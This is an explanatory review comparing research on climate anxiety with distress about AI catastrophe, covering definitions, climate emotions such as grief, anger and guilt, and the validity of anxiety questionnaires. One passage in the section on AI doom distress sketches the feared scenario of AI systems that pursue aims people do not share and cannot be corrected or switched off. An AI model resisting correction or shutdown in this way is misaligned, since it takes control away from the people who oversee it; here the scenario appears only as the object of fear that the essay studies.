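# Climate anxiety research as a model for understanding distress about AI catastrophe

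## What climate anxiety and distress about AI catastrophe are

Climate anxiety is anxious distress about climate change, ranging from mild unease to symptoms that disrupt daily life. Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure it, surveyed young people about it in many countries and run a few treatment trials. AI doom distress is a newer and narrower subject. It is distress at the prospect that artificial intelligence will kill humanity or permanently disempower it. There is little research on it, and therapists, youth organisations and people who write about AI risk have begun to draw on work about climate anxiety to understand it. How useful that work is depends first on what the terms cover, and writers on both subjects use them loosely.

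### Eco-anxiety, climate anxiety and climate worry

Eco-anxiety is a wider term than climate anxiety, covering distress about pollution, species loss and other environmental damage as well as climate change. Soron (2025), in *Eco-Anxiety Rising*, traces its first known appearance in print to a 1990 Washington Post article in which Lisa Leff mentioned in passing that eco-anxiety had become "a national ailment" that year. Journalists and activists used the term before academics took it up in the 2010s.

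The best-known definition, "a chronic fear of environmental doom", comes from a 2017 report by the American Psychological Association. Both Soron and *It's Time to Talk about Climate Anxiety*, an explainer from the American environmental group NRDC, give that report as the source. Many writers, including Orrù and Mannarini (2024) in *Psychological impact of climate change emergency*, wrongly credit the definition to the Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht. Albrecht's own definition, from 2012, is a "generalized sense that the ecological foundations of existence are in the process of collapse", which describes how the world looks to a person rather than a lasting fear. Soron prefers it because it conveys more of the existential insecurity involved. *Eco-anxiety as a public health imperative* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars find the 2017 wording too narrow and too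 quick to suggest an illness.

Neither definition has become standard. Orrù and Mannarini report that researchers have measured the concept in more than ten different ways. Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026) offer a careful recent definition in *Scoping review*, which examined 51 studies of people under 25. They describe climate anxiety as apprehension about the future, and a chronic and potentially existential fear, in the face of consequences that a person expects to be dangerous but cannot predict or control. They use the term for eco-anxiety too. Du and colleagues instead treat climate anxiety as the part of eco-anxiety that concerns the climate, which is more useful for comparing one threat with another. The two main catalogues of psychiatric diagnoses, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, list neither climate anxiety nor eco-anxiety. A severe case may still meet the criteria for an existing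 diagnosis, such as generalised anxiety disorder, with ecological concern as the main source of stress.

Climate worry is concern about climate change, and it need not involve symptoms. It consists mainly of thoughts, more in words than in images, about what may happen to the climate and what would follow. Anxiety is broader, and its signs in the *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale* include fear, poor concentration, nausea and disturbed sleep. The distinction is not sharp. *Coming to terms with climate change*, a glossary for researchers, treats worry that has become persistent, repetitive and hard to manage as a possible sign of climate anxiety.

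Functional impairment means that distress interferes with sleep, study, work or relationships. It is distinct from worry itself, since a person can worry a great deal about the climate and still sleep well and meet deadlines.

Kühner and Zacher (2026), in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, found that people can worry about climate change without having much climate anxiety. They surveyed 1,152 German adults up to four times over nine months. Worry averaged 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5, while climate anxiety, measured with statements such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to concentrate", averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who worried more also tended to score higher on anxiety (a correlation of 0.44), but a statistical model that treated all the answers as signs of a single condition fitted the data badly. Most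 of the anxiety items describe some kind of impairment, so the low average reflects severe climate anxiety, and milder unease could still be common.

Some researchers question the word "anxiety". *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?*, a study of a representative Spanish sample, suggests that researchers may have chosen the term because it attracts attention to a neglected problem. Estimates of how many young people have climate anxiety, worry, concern or distress range from 18% to 90% across the studies that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers attribute this range to inconsistent definitions and questionnaires.

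### AI anxiety and its five domains

AI anxiety is also a broad term. In the literature review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, the psychiatrist So Hye Jo (2026) defines it as fear, anxiety and stress that come from too little understanding of, or control over, AI's development and possible effects. It differs from technostress, which is the strain of using technology and comes from things like information overload and constant software updates. AI anxiety is more about what AI systems are and may become, which individual users cannot control.

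Jo starts from eight fears that the researchers Li and Huang listed in 2020 and regroups them into five domains.

| Domain | What the person fears | Fears on the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and adaptation | Failing to learn the new tools or to keep pace with them | Learning |
| Job and role loss | Losing work to AI, and with it identity and a sense of worth | Job displacement |
| Distrust and loss of control | That AI systems spy on people, or make decisions nobody can explain | Privacy, bias, lack of transparency |
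| Identity and the human–machine boundary | That machines have minds of their own, and that humans are no longer unique | Artificial consciousness, ethical violations |
| Existential and catastrophic future | That AI will threaten human survival or the safety of society | Existential risk |

In the table, "loss of control" in Jo's third domain refers to everyday experiences, such as a job applicant's helplessness before an automated decision. People who write about AI risk generally use the phrase for the moment when humanity can no longer govern its machines, which belongs in the fifth domain.

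Jo regards AI anxiety as a source of stress rather than a diagnosis. In Jo's view, it can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression and other problems in people who are already vulnerable, though Jo describes the evidence for this as limited. One of the few figures in the review comes from a survey of 217 Romanian adults, in which stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show what caused what. It also used a general technostress questionnaire and does not address fear of extinction.

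### AI doom distress

AI doom distress is the part of the fifth domain that concerns AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. The fear is roughly that companies are building systems that may surpass human intelligence and that increasingly act on their own. If such systems pursue aims that people do not share, and nobody can correct them or switch them off, they could kill everyone or leave people alive with no further say over their own future. Jo observes that these fears can be persistent but poorly defined, and that imagined scenarios, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen them.

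In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a poll two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. Such agreement is closer to climate worry than to climate anxiety, because a person can hold an opinion about global priorities without being distressed.

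Some people's distress goes much further. *an appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned with AI risk write. Its author, an English literature graduate, describes spending "every free second" searching for expert estimates of when AI will match human abilities in general and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, a probability often called p(doom). The author found seasoned experts who thought doom almost inevitable within a few years, and forecasters who put the odds below 1%. A single post cannot show how common this level of distress is.

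In practice the five domains overlap. Jo expects distrust of AI systems to add to wider fears about human survival. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on social media comments to list AI harms, and puts career fears and "existential threat narratives" in one category. The distinction still matters for a comparison with climate anxiety, because retraining may help someone who fears losing a job but does nothing about the prospect of extinction. Most studies of AI anxiety have recruited students, workers and users of the technology, whose high scores may have little to do with catastrophe.

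### Who has compared the two

Writers on AI risk were drawing the comparison by 2023 or soon after. On the same forum, the pseudonymous author tcelferact, responding to the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, complained that much climate reporting spreads anxiety to relieve the writers' own, and that posts about AI extinction had started to do the same. tcelferact suggested that writers ask themselves what they want readers to do. Some commenters objected that truth should come before comfort. Another argued that anger moves people to act together, whereas despair leaves them passive. The discussion was about how to write for frightened people and only indirectly about their fear.

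Other comparisons from these circles are looser. *Another Way to Be Okay*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists AI and climate change among the reasons a person might be "gravely worried" and addresses anyone badly frightened by any of them. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, finds an "uncanny resemblance" between the two public debates, which both feature talk of doomsday and suspicion of corporate interests, though this does not show that the people caught up in them feel alike.

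The fullest version comes from Tveit and Valdez, writing for Community Foundations of Canada, a network of local charitable foundations. Under the heading "We've Seen This Before: Climate Anxiety", they argue that climate change and AI are similar in global reach and existential weight, and that either could do irreversible harm. They add that taking action relieves climate anxiety and should relieve AI anxiety too. For climate anxiety, they cite a survey of young people and report that 59% felt "extreme concern", but that figure includes everyone who was very *or* extremely worried. Their AI examples are mostly facial recognition, biased algorithms and automation, and they warn against "doom-and-gloom fatalism". They are therefore discussing AI anxiety in the broad sense, and they say little about AI doom distress.

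Blashki (2026), a clinician who teaches at the University of Melbourne, makes the comparison in a single remark in *I think I have AI anxiety*. Blashki writes that anxiety about health, the environment or technology usually eases once the concerns become specific and actionable, and that "AI is no different". This deserves some weight because it comes from clinical experience. But Blashki also says that fears of an AI apocalypse are not everyday concerns for most people, so the patients behind the remark were probably anxious about other things.

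By October 2026 the general press was covering the subject. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes two therapists. Mark Wilkes speaks of "techistential dread", the vertigo of wondering whether the next advance will help or harm. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that in her clinical lifetime she had "never seen an existential threat like this". Neither remark mentions the climate, and Thompson's is evidence against the comparison with climate anxiety because she describes the threat as new.

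### What makes one case a model for another

A finding about one condition supports a conclusion about another when the same causes are at work in both. Doctors can learn something about a painkiller's effects in teenagers from a trial in adults because the drug acts on the same chemistry in both groups. Surface similarity is much weaker evidence. A headache caused by dehydration and one caused by a tumour can feel the same, but drinking water treats only the first.

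Patrick Kennedy-Williams, a clinical psychologist in Oxford who treats climate anxiety, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that helping patients with a phobia or social anxiety is partly about "recalibrating their sense of risk and threats". He does not usually attempt this with climate anxiety, because "the threat is real". The same poor sleep and racing thoughts can come from overestimating a danger or from understanding a real one. Therapists have not settled which applies to distress about AI catastrophe. Jo's suggested treatments for AI anxiety include correcting overestimates of probability, which is closer to the approach for a phobia.

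Climate anxiety and distress about AI catastrophe plausibly share at least one cause. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues put uncertainty and lack of control at the centre of climate anxiety, and Jo describes the fifth domain as distress about large threats that are hard to predict, influence or control. This overlap is the best reason to expect climate anxiety research to be useful here. But Jo also cites a wide literature in which the same two factors underlie many kinds of anxiety, so if nothing else connects climate anxiety and AI distress, general anxiety research would be just as useful.

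The test can be applied to Kühner and Zacher's finding that people who knew more about climate change worried more but had less climate anxiety. Jo cites a similar result for AI, that people who understand the technology better tend to have less AI anxiety. But reading more about AI risk may not help frightened people. Kühner and Zacher mention that climate knowledge may go with lower anxiety because it reduces uncertainty and gives a sense of control, but the literature graduate on the forum read more about AI risk and found only a wider spread of opinion. The link in the German study also came from comparing different people. When the same person scored higher than usual on a knowledge test, their anxiety was not measurably lower.

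Climate anxiety and AI doom distress could have different causes because the threats differ in timescale, in how much ordinary people can do about them, individually or together, and in how far experts agree. Climate damage has begun and will build over decades, while many people with AI doom distress expect a catastrophe within years, and perhaps all at once. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites AI researchers whose estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from 99% (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun).

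## Kinds of climate emotion and which have an AI counterpart

Anxiety is often not the most common emotion people have about climate change. In a 2019 survey of 2,070 Finns, 44% reported frustration about climate change, 39% powerlessness, 34% sadness, 31% anger and 25% anxiety. If distress about AI is as mixed, research on climate anxiety alone can explain only part of it.

The Finnish figures appear in *Toward a Taxonomy of Climate Emotions* (Pihkala, 2022), the fullest attempt to sort these emotions. Pihkala relied mainly on 14 studies that each discussed at least five climate emotions with some empirical support. Nearly all the most relevant ones covered fear, worry and anxiety; sadness and grief; guilt and shame; and hope and empowerment. Most also covered anger or frustration. The full list is much longer and includes surprise, disgust and love. Pihkala found no climate research on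 a few of the listed emotions, including envy, but added them because theory suggested they should exist. An emotion's inclusion in the list, or in the *Climate Emotions Wheel*, a popular chart based on Pihkala's research, therefore does not mean that many people feel it.

### What each emotion is about

An emotion is about something, called its object, and usually inclines people towards some kind of action. The distinctions below follow Pihkala and, for grief, *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* (Comtesse, Ertl and colleagues, 2021).

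| Emotion | What it is about | What it tends to lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | A possible harm that is uncertain and hard to control | Working out how to respond or, when stronger, rumination and paralysis |
| Grief | Something valued that has gone or is going | Yearning and withdrawal, sometimes a stronger commitment to what is left |
| Anger | An injustice, and whoever is responsible for it | Opposing those responsible |
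| Guilt | Something one has done or failed to do | Making amends |
| Powerlessness | One's own inability to affect the outcome | Resignation or numbness |

A climate emotion can have an AI counterpart only if AI gives people the same kind of thing to feel it about. The emotion's definition is enough to check this, but only evidence from people distressed about AI can show that they feel it. There is a little such evidence for anxiety, since the literature graduate who spent every free moment looking up expert estimates of doom was behaving as anxious people do. The comparisons for solastalgia, grief, anger and guilt are only conceptual. They show that an emotion would make sense in a given case, but not how many people feel it.

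### Solastalgia

Solastalgia is distress at the degradation of one's home environment while one still lives there. Albrecht (2005), in *Solastalgia*, coined the word from "solace", "desolation" and the Greek ending for pain. He did so after residents of the Upper Hunter Valley in New South Wales kept phoning for help against open-cut coal mines and power station pollution. The callers sounded homesick, although they had not left home. Doctors once treated nostalgia as an illness and sent homesick soldiers home to recover, but that could not help these residents because their home itself had changed. They also had no real say over the mines, so powerlessness was part of the condition from the start.

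The evidence for solastalgia comes mostly from interviews. One exception is *Validation of an environmental distress scale* (2007), which used a mailed questionnaire with a solastalgia section to compare people in the mining area with people in a nearby farming area. The response rate was 41% (203 replies), and the two groups differed as predicted. But Comtesse and colleagues reported in 2021 that no study had directly tested how solastalgia relates to mental health.

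An illustrator whose clients now generate their pictures with AI and pay only for corrections had no say in the change and may no longer find comfort in the work. Whether this is solastalgia depends on which passage of Albrecht's text one applies. One passage allows for solastalgia wherever "pervasive change to the existing order" threatens a person's sense of place, and lists rapid institutional change among the causes. Another ties it to direct experience of damage to the physical environment. The illustrator's distress resembles solastalgia, but calling it that stretches the word because a trade is not a physical environment.

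A person who fears extinction from AI does not have solastalgia, even in the broader sense that Albrecht gave the term. He extended it to people who think of the whole Earth as home and are distressed by television footage of the Amazon being cleared, but they are reacting to damage that has already happened. Someone who reads about AI risk may also find that ordinary life has lost its comfort, though because of something they expect to happen. The comfort could return if they came to believe the danger was small, whereas a Hunter Valley resident would still live beside a mine after changing their mind about coal.

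### Ecological grief

Ecological grief is grief over ecological losses that have happened or are expected. *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change-related loss* (Cunsolo and Ellis, 2018) calls it a "natural and legitimate response". Cunsolo and Ellis drew on their separate research, totalling almost 20 years, with Inuit in Arctic Canada and farming families in Western Australia. Their essay *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (2018) describes three kinds of loss that cause it.

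The first is physical loss. Melting sea ice kept Inuit from hunting grounds and culturally important places. One Australian farmer went indoors during dust storms because watching the farm blow away was unbearable.

People also grieve for knowledge and the identity that rests on it. Older Inuit hunters can no longer rely on what they learned from earlier generations, because the weather and the land have changed. One hunter was hurt at the thought of never showing his grandchildren "the way we used to do it", and told nobody. Undark's *It's Time to Talk About Ecological Grief* (2019) reports that Cunsolo calls such mourning disenfranchised grief, or grief that people do not openly acknowledge. Public ceremonies are one response. *Beyond crisis and grief* describes the funeral Iceland held in August 2019 for Okjökull, the first glacier it lost to climate change.

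The third kind is anticipatory grief, or grief over losses still to come. One farmer said that losing the family farm would be "sadder than losing a person".

The illustrator's case fits the second kind better than it fits solastalgia. Drawing, like reading the ice, takes years to learn and becomes part of who a person is. Comtesse and colleagues also cite research that found yearning, the central feature of grief, in people who had lost jobs, although that research was not about AI. Unlike the hunter, whose knowledge no longer matches the ice, the illustrator draws as well as ever but has lost the demand for it. The illustrator's grief is about work and belongs to AI anxiety in the broad sense.

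Anticipatory grief is the kind most relevant to AI doom distress because it requires only an expected loss. A parent who expects catastrophe within ten years might mourn the adult life their young child will not have. But researchers disagree about whether an expected loss produces grief. Comtesse and colleagues think it mainly produces anxiety. They reserve the term "ecological grief" for losses that have already occurred, or for future moments that bring a present loss to mind, such as being unable to teach one's children to ski on the mountain where one learned. On their view, most people with AI doom distress are anxious rather than grieving.

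The interviews do not settle whether people feel anticipatory grief about AI, because the farmers who feared losing their land had already seen its soil blow away. People who fear extinction from AI have usually lost nothing to it yet, so their grief would have to rest on belief alone. Whether they grieve probably depends on how sure they are. Someone who puts the chance at 10% has little reason to mourn, even with a great deal to fear, while someone who thinks extinction almost certain is more like the relative of a dying patient. If so, anticipatory grief about AI should be most common among people who think extinction most likely, which a survey could check.

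Fernandez Velasco and Richardson (2025), in *Ecological grief as a shared emotion*, argue that ecological grief is about the possibilities people lose when they lose a place. This makes grief before a catastrophe easier to understand, because a person who has stopped believing in a long future may already feel that possibilities have closed. No place has been lost, though, and the possibilities may still be open.

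### Anger and powerlessness

People need someone to blame in order to feel angry. In *From anger to action*, Stanley, Hogg and colleagues (2021) used a national survey to separate the effects of anger about the climate from those of anxiety and of low mood, which they call eco-depression. Mad in America's *Moving From Eco-Anxiety to Eco-Anger Can Help Us Confront Climate Change* describes the design. The participants were Australians who accepted that human activity influences the climate. They rated from 0 to 100 how angry, frustrated, anxious, afraid, depressed and miserable climate change made them. They also completed a standard 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and reported how often they took climate action, alone or with others.

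| Emotion about climate change | General depression, anxiety and stress | Personal action | Collective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-anger | Lower | More | More |
| Eco-anxiety | Higher | No link | Less |
| Eco-depression | Higher | No link | More |

The researchers had expected eco-depression to hold people back, but it was linked with more collective action. This also fits poorly with the view in *Claiming ecological grief* that sadness goes with resignation. People who scored high on one of the three emotions tended to score high on the others, so most angry respondents were probably anxious too. The study suggests that, among people who are equally anxious and depressed, the angrier ones have somewhat better mental health. It does not show that making people angry would improve their mental health. Taking part in protests might make people angrier, and people in better mental health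 may find it easier to stay angry without despairing. Stanley and colleagues suggest that campaigners may do better with messages based on anger, but a correlation is not enough to support that.

Other research on eco-anger is thin. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 studies that included young adults. The review could combine results only for eco-anxiety, which correlated at about 0.3 with general depression, anxiety and stress. There was too little evidence on anger or guilt, and every study of eco-anger had used questions written for that study. The thesis *Emotions and distress in response to the climate crisis* also found that angrier people did more for the environment. Problem-focused coping, which means dealing directly with the source of stress, partly explained the link.

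It may also matter why people are angry. Stanley, Leviston and colleagues (2025), in *The various forms of anger about climate change in Australia*, surveyed 5,244 people, of whom 48.6% were at least "somewhat" angry. The reasons they gave fell into 13 main categories. The most common was other people's inaction and apathy, followed by climate deniers and big polluters.

Anger about AI has similar targets, including the companies that build the systems, the governments that let them and the people who dismiss the danger. Blame may even be easier to assign than for climate change, because only a few companies build the most capable systems while billions of people burn fuel. The heads of some of those companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept building, which angry people may find especially galling. It is much less clear that this anger would be associated with better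 mental health. In Australia, angry people also did more in their own lives to limit climate change, but someone worried about AI extinction has few comparable habits to change.

Grief over powerlessness applies more easily to AI. In *Climate change, cultural continuity and ecological grief*, Markkula, Turunen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 members of reindeer herding communities in the Sámi homeland in Finland and analysed written survey answers. They looked for the three kinds of grief that Cunsolo and Ellis describe and found a fourth, over having no power in decisions about the environment. In 2021, for example, Finland and Norway banned salmon fishing on the River Teno because stocks had collapsed. The Sámi parliament objected that the ban violated the Sámi people's constitutional right to maintain their culture, and that restrictions should fall mainly on sport fishing. The herders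 were therefore distressed partly by the loss of the salmon and partly by how others had responded to it. The illustrator and the person who fears extinction could both feel this second kind of distress, since neither has much say in how companies develop AI. The person who fears extinction could feel it before any damage has happened.

### Guilt

Guilt is about having done something wrong, while shame is about being a bad or inadequate person. In the Finnish survey, 24% of people recognised climate guilt in themselves, 18% recognised climate shame, and 31% felt a desire to make amends. Climate guilt has an obvious basis for anyone who drives a petrol car, because every journey adds a tiny amount of carbon dioxide to the air, and the driver could reduce that amount.

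A chatbot user has less reason to feel guilty about extinction than a driver has to feel guilty about climate change, because asking for a recipe does not bring a catastrophe closer in the way that burning petrol warms the planet. But a subscription helps fund a company that is building more capable systems, so a user who believes those systems could kill everyone might feel guilty about paying for one. Guilt about the electricity used to produce each answer is a form of climate guilt.

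An AI developer who trains the most capable systems contributes far more directly than the driver or the user. But the harm may never happen, so the developer's guilt would be about risking other people's lives. A drunk driver who gets home safely can feel guilt of this kind. Developers who think a more careless company would otherwise build the same system may feel none, and some may believe their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

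People can also feel guilt or shame on behalf of a group. Pihkala describes "species shame", shame at belonging to a destructive humanity, and someone who has never used a chatbot could feel the same about AI. For most people, the sense of not doing enough may be a closer match. In Finland, 44% felt inadequate in the face of climate change, nearly twice as many as felt guilty. People can feel inadequate without having helped cause the harm, if the problem seems to require more than they can give. The literature graduate hints at this in the title of the forum post, appealing for help to "people who are smarter than me".

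## Scales that measure climate anxiety and what they would measure about AI

Only a survey could show how many people are anxious, angry or grieving about AI catastrophe, and its accuracy would depend on its questions. Climate researchers have struggled with the same problem. Their two main questionnaires, or scales, would be easy to reword for AI, but knowing what the reworded versions measured would be much harder.

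### How researchers build and test a scale

*Assessing eco-anxiety across the lifespan* (Samarawickrama, Richmond and colleagues, 2025) describes how these scales are usually developed. Researchers draw on theory and existing scales to write a large pool of statements, or items. They drop or reword some after expert feedback and a small trial, then give the remaining items to a large sample and analyse the answers.

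Suppose a scale for exam nerves has four items: sleeping badly before an exam, waking in the night, avoiding talk about exams and leaving revision notes unopened. If answers to the two sleep items are closely correlated, and so are answers to the two avoidance items, but the pairs are only loosely related to each other, the scale probably measures two things. Each is a factor, an unobserved quantity that explains why answers to certain items are correlated.

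Reliability is the consistency of the scores. One kind is agreement among the items, often measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k items with an average correlation of r. If the four exam items correlate at 0.5 on average, alpha is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8, which researchers usually regard as good. Another kind is stability, meaning that the same people get similar scores a few weeks apart. A very reliable scale can still lack validity, because it might measure poor sleep in general and have little to do with exams.

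If a researcher hands out the exam scale during the summer holidays, most answers will be the lowest option. This is called a floor effect. It hides the difference between calm and slightly nervous students, and it tends to weaken the scale's correlations with other measures.

Random error also makes the correlation between two scales' scores weaker than the correlation between the things they measure. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.64, the estimated correlation between the underlying factors, called the latent correlation, is 0.64 / √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8.

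### The Climate Anxiety Scale and the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale

Clayton and Karazsia published the Climate Anxiety Scale in 2020 to detect clinically significant anxiety about climate change. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* (Hempel, Geiger and Betsch, 2025) describes the scale's 13 items, eight on cognitive and emotional impairment and five on functional impairment, which people answer on a five-point scale. One item is "I find myself crying because of climate change". Critics object that the scale measures the consequences of anxiety and largely misses the feeling itself.

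Researchers have used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale in 37 countries, more than any other scale of its kind, but several independent teams could not fully reproduce its two factors, cognitive-emotional impairment and functional impairment. A German team dropped one item and regrouped the rest, combining five of the cognitive-emotional items with four of the functional ones in a new factor called behavioural symptoms. When Hempel and colleagues tested both versions, the two factors correlated at 0.98 in the original and 0.93 in the German one. With correlations that high, a separate score for functional impairment adds almost no information, although it is the score a therapist would most want.

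The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, which Hogg and colleagues published in 2021, also has 13 items. People report how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks when thinking about climate change and other environmental conditions, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). There are four subscales:

- affective symptoms (four items), such as "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge"
- rumination (three items), such as "Unable to stop thinking about past events related to climate change"
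- behavioural symptoms (three items), such as "Difficulty enjoying social situations with family and friends"
- anxiety about personal impact (three items), such as "Feeling anxious about your personal responsibility to help address environmental problems"

Sixteen papers have replicated these four factors, but researchers disagree about whether to add their scores into a total. Larionow, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Eco-Anxiety with the Polish Version of the 13-Item Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale*, advise against it. Among their 634 Polish adults, the correlations between subscales ranged from 0.17 to 0.69 and a single factor fitted the data badly. In Hempel and colleagues' German sample, the same correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, and a total made sense. The Polish study recruited volunteers through social media, mostly young women, which may explain part of the difference.

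Two of the affective items come word for word from a short screening test for general anxiety. Only the instructions connect them with the environment, so someone who skims the instructions may report how nervous they are in general. Larionow and colleagues checked for this by analysing the Hogg items together with four questions on general anxiety and depression. The general questions formed a separate factor, which suggests that most respondents distinguished general distress from anxiety about the environment. The scores were only moderately stable. When 95 Polish students answered twice, two weeks apart, agreement ranged from 0.49 for behavioural symptoms to 0.72 for affective symptoms, where 1 means perfect agreement.

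### Which scales reviewers recommend

Samarawickrama and colleagues compared 12 scales for climate anxiety or eco-anxiety, using 67 articles. They recommend the Hogg scale for eco-anxiety in adults, including young adults. For climate anxiety, they prefer the anxiety subscale of the Inventory of Climate Emotions to the more popular Climate Anxiety Scale, though they want to see it tested in more countries. Marczak and colleagues published the inventory in 2023 to measure several emotions about climate change, including anger and sorrow. Its anxiety items cover only feelings, not sleep, work or relationships.

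An AI version of the inventory could show whether people who fear catastrophe are also angry or grieving, which neither of the 13-item scales can do. Hempel and colleagues point out that anxiety, anger and sorrow correlate highly in studies that use the inventory, so an AI version might not separate them well.

The reviewers also make six recommendations for future scales. Items should measure only anxiety, because five of the 12 scales mix in other emotions. The Eco-Anxiety Questionnaire, for example, has an item about being angry that many people fail to do even basic things for the environment. Items should also cover feelings, thoughts, behaviour and daily functioning. Developers should follow established guidelines and report how they chose their items, and they should test reliability and validity thoroughly. They should include a wider range of ages, since no scale exists for children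 under 12, and work in more varied places, especially those directly affected by climate change.

Most of this advice would apply unchanged to a scale for AI doom distress. The last point would need adapting, because no region is suffering an AI catastrophe. The people most exposed to the idea of one work on AI risk or read about it a lot, and a sample of the general public would contain very few of them.

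### Two names for one kind of distress

Hempel and colleagues gave both 13-item scales to 1,003 German adults in September 2023, with quotas for age, gender and federal state. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.58 to 0.69 between the two sets of scores. Hempel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 after correcting for measurement error, and concluded that both scales measure the same thing. They call it climate anxiety rather than eco-anxiety because, apart from the instructions, only one Hogg item explicitly mentions other environmental threats.

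The evidence for a single factor is a little weaker than this conclusion suggests. A model with one general factor fitted exactly as well as a model with two correlated factors, because both predict the same correlations among the answers. Hempel and colleagues therefore could not use the data to choose between them, and chose the single factor because it is simpler. The two factors had a correlation of 0.83, so they share about 69% of their variation (0.83 squared), which leaves some room for a real difference.

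The jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. A therapist who looks up studies of eco-anxiety may miss a useful one on climate anxiety. If a study using an eco-anxiety scale contradicts one using a climate anxiety scale, researchers may look for a difference between two conditions when only the questions differ.

The general factor correlated at 0.36 with neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel negative emotions and cope poorly with stress. People who are easily distressed therefore tend to have more climate anxiety, but neuroticism accounts for only about 13% of the variation, which is good evidence that the scales measure more than neuroticism.

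Both scales also showed strong floor effects, because most of their items describe symptoms that most people in the general public do not have. The true correlation with neuroticism may therefore be higher. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* extended the Hogg scale's two-week period to six months to make high scores as likely as possible. Hempel and colleagues propose a more basic change. They would measure anxious feelings and thoughts separately from impairment, and test the impairment questions on people who are impaired. A scale for AI doom distress would need this separation even more, because many people have never thought much about AI catastrophe and would answer "not at all" throughout.

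### What the AI Anxiety Scale covers

Research on AI has the opposite problem, with one name for several fears. The main instrument is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. It has 21 items, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, pools the results of studies that used the scale. In the table, the number of items comes from Du (2026), *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, and the examples come from *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*.

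| Subscale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent" |
| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" |

The sociotechnical blindness subscale is named for the idea that people fear AI partly because they overlook the humans who design and run it. Studies disagree about what belongs in it. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) used only the learning and job replacement items, but among them was the statement about dependence that the table lists under sociotechnical blindness. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, describes the subscale as covering misconceptions about AI autonomy and malfunction.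 This is the closest the scale comes to measuring fear of catastrophe, and the word "misconceptions" implies that the fear is mistaken.

At most four of the 21 items relate to losing control of AI. Someone terrified of that but calm about everything else might answer 7 to those four items and 1 to the other 17, for a total of 45 out of a possible 147. The 453 Chinese music students in Du's survey averaged about 84. A student who answered 7 to every item on learning and jobs and 1 to the rest would score 105 without any fear of catastrophe. A high total on this scale is therefore very weak evidence of distress about AI catastrophe, and a low total does not rule it out.

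### Attempts to measure existential fear of AI

An older American measure, the Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence scale, has four items, which measure how afraid people are of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, people trusting AI to do work, and artificial intelligence itself. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticise this mixture and argue that researchers should measure perceived threat separately from fear. A person can judge something dangerous without fearing it, for example because they expect to cope. Their scale is about AI in lending, hiring and medicine, but the distinction matters just as much for catastrophe, because two people who think an AI catastrophe is equally likely may differ greatly in how frightened they are.

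In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the existential side of AI anxiety. In the second half of 2023, they surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media, excluding anyone with a history of mental illness. They adapted an existing 13-item questionnaire on existential anxiety, which covers death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation, by adding a phrase about recent AI development before each item. People answered yes or no to statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The paper reports that 96% had a fear of death linked to AI.

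That figure is not a credible measure of fear of AI. None of the items mentions extinction or any other harm from AI, and nobody answered a version without the added phrase, so the effect of the phrase is unknown. Of the 300 respondents, 143 said they were not aware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves. The questionnaire has two items on death, and the 96% includes everyone who gave an anxious answer to either. Only 168 people (56%) gave anxious answers to both. Another 103 agreed that thoughts of death often made them anxious and also that they were *not* anxious about death because they were prepared for it. A likely explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Respondents may also have found the long sentences confusing.

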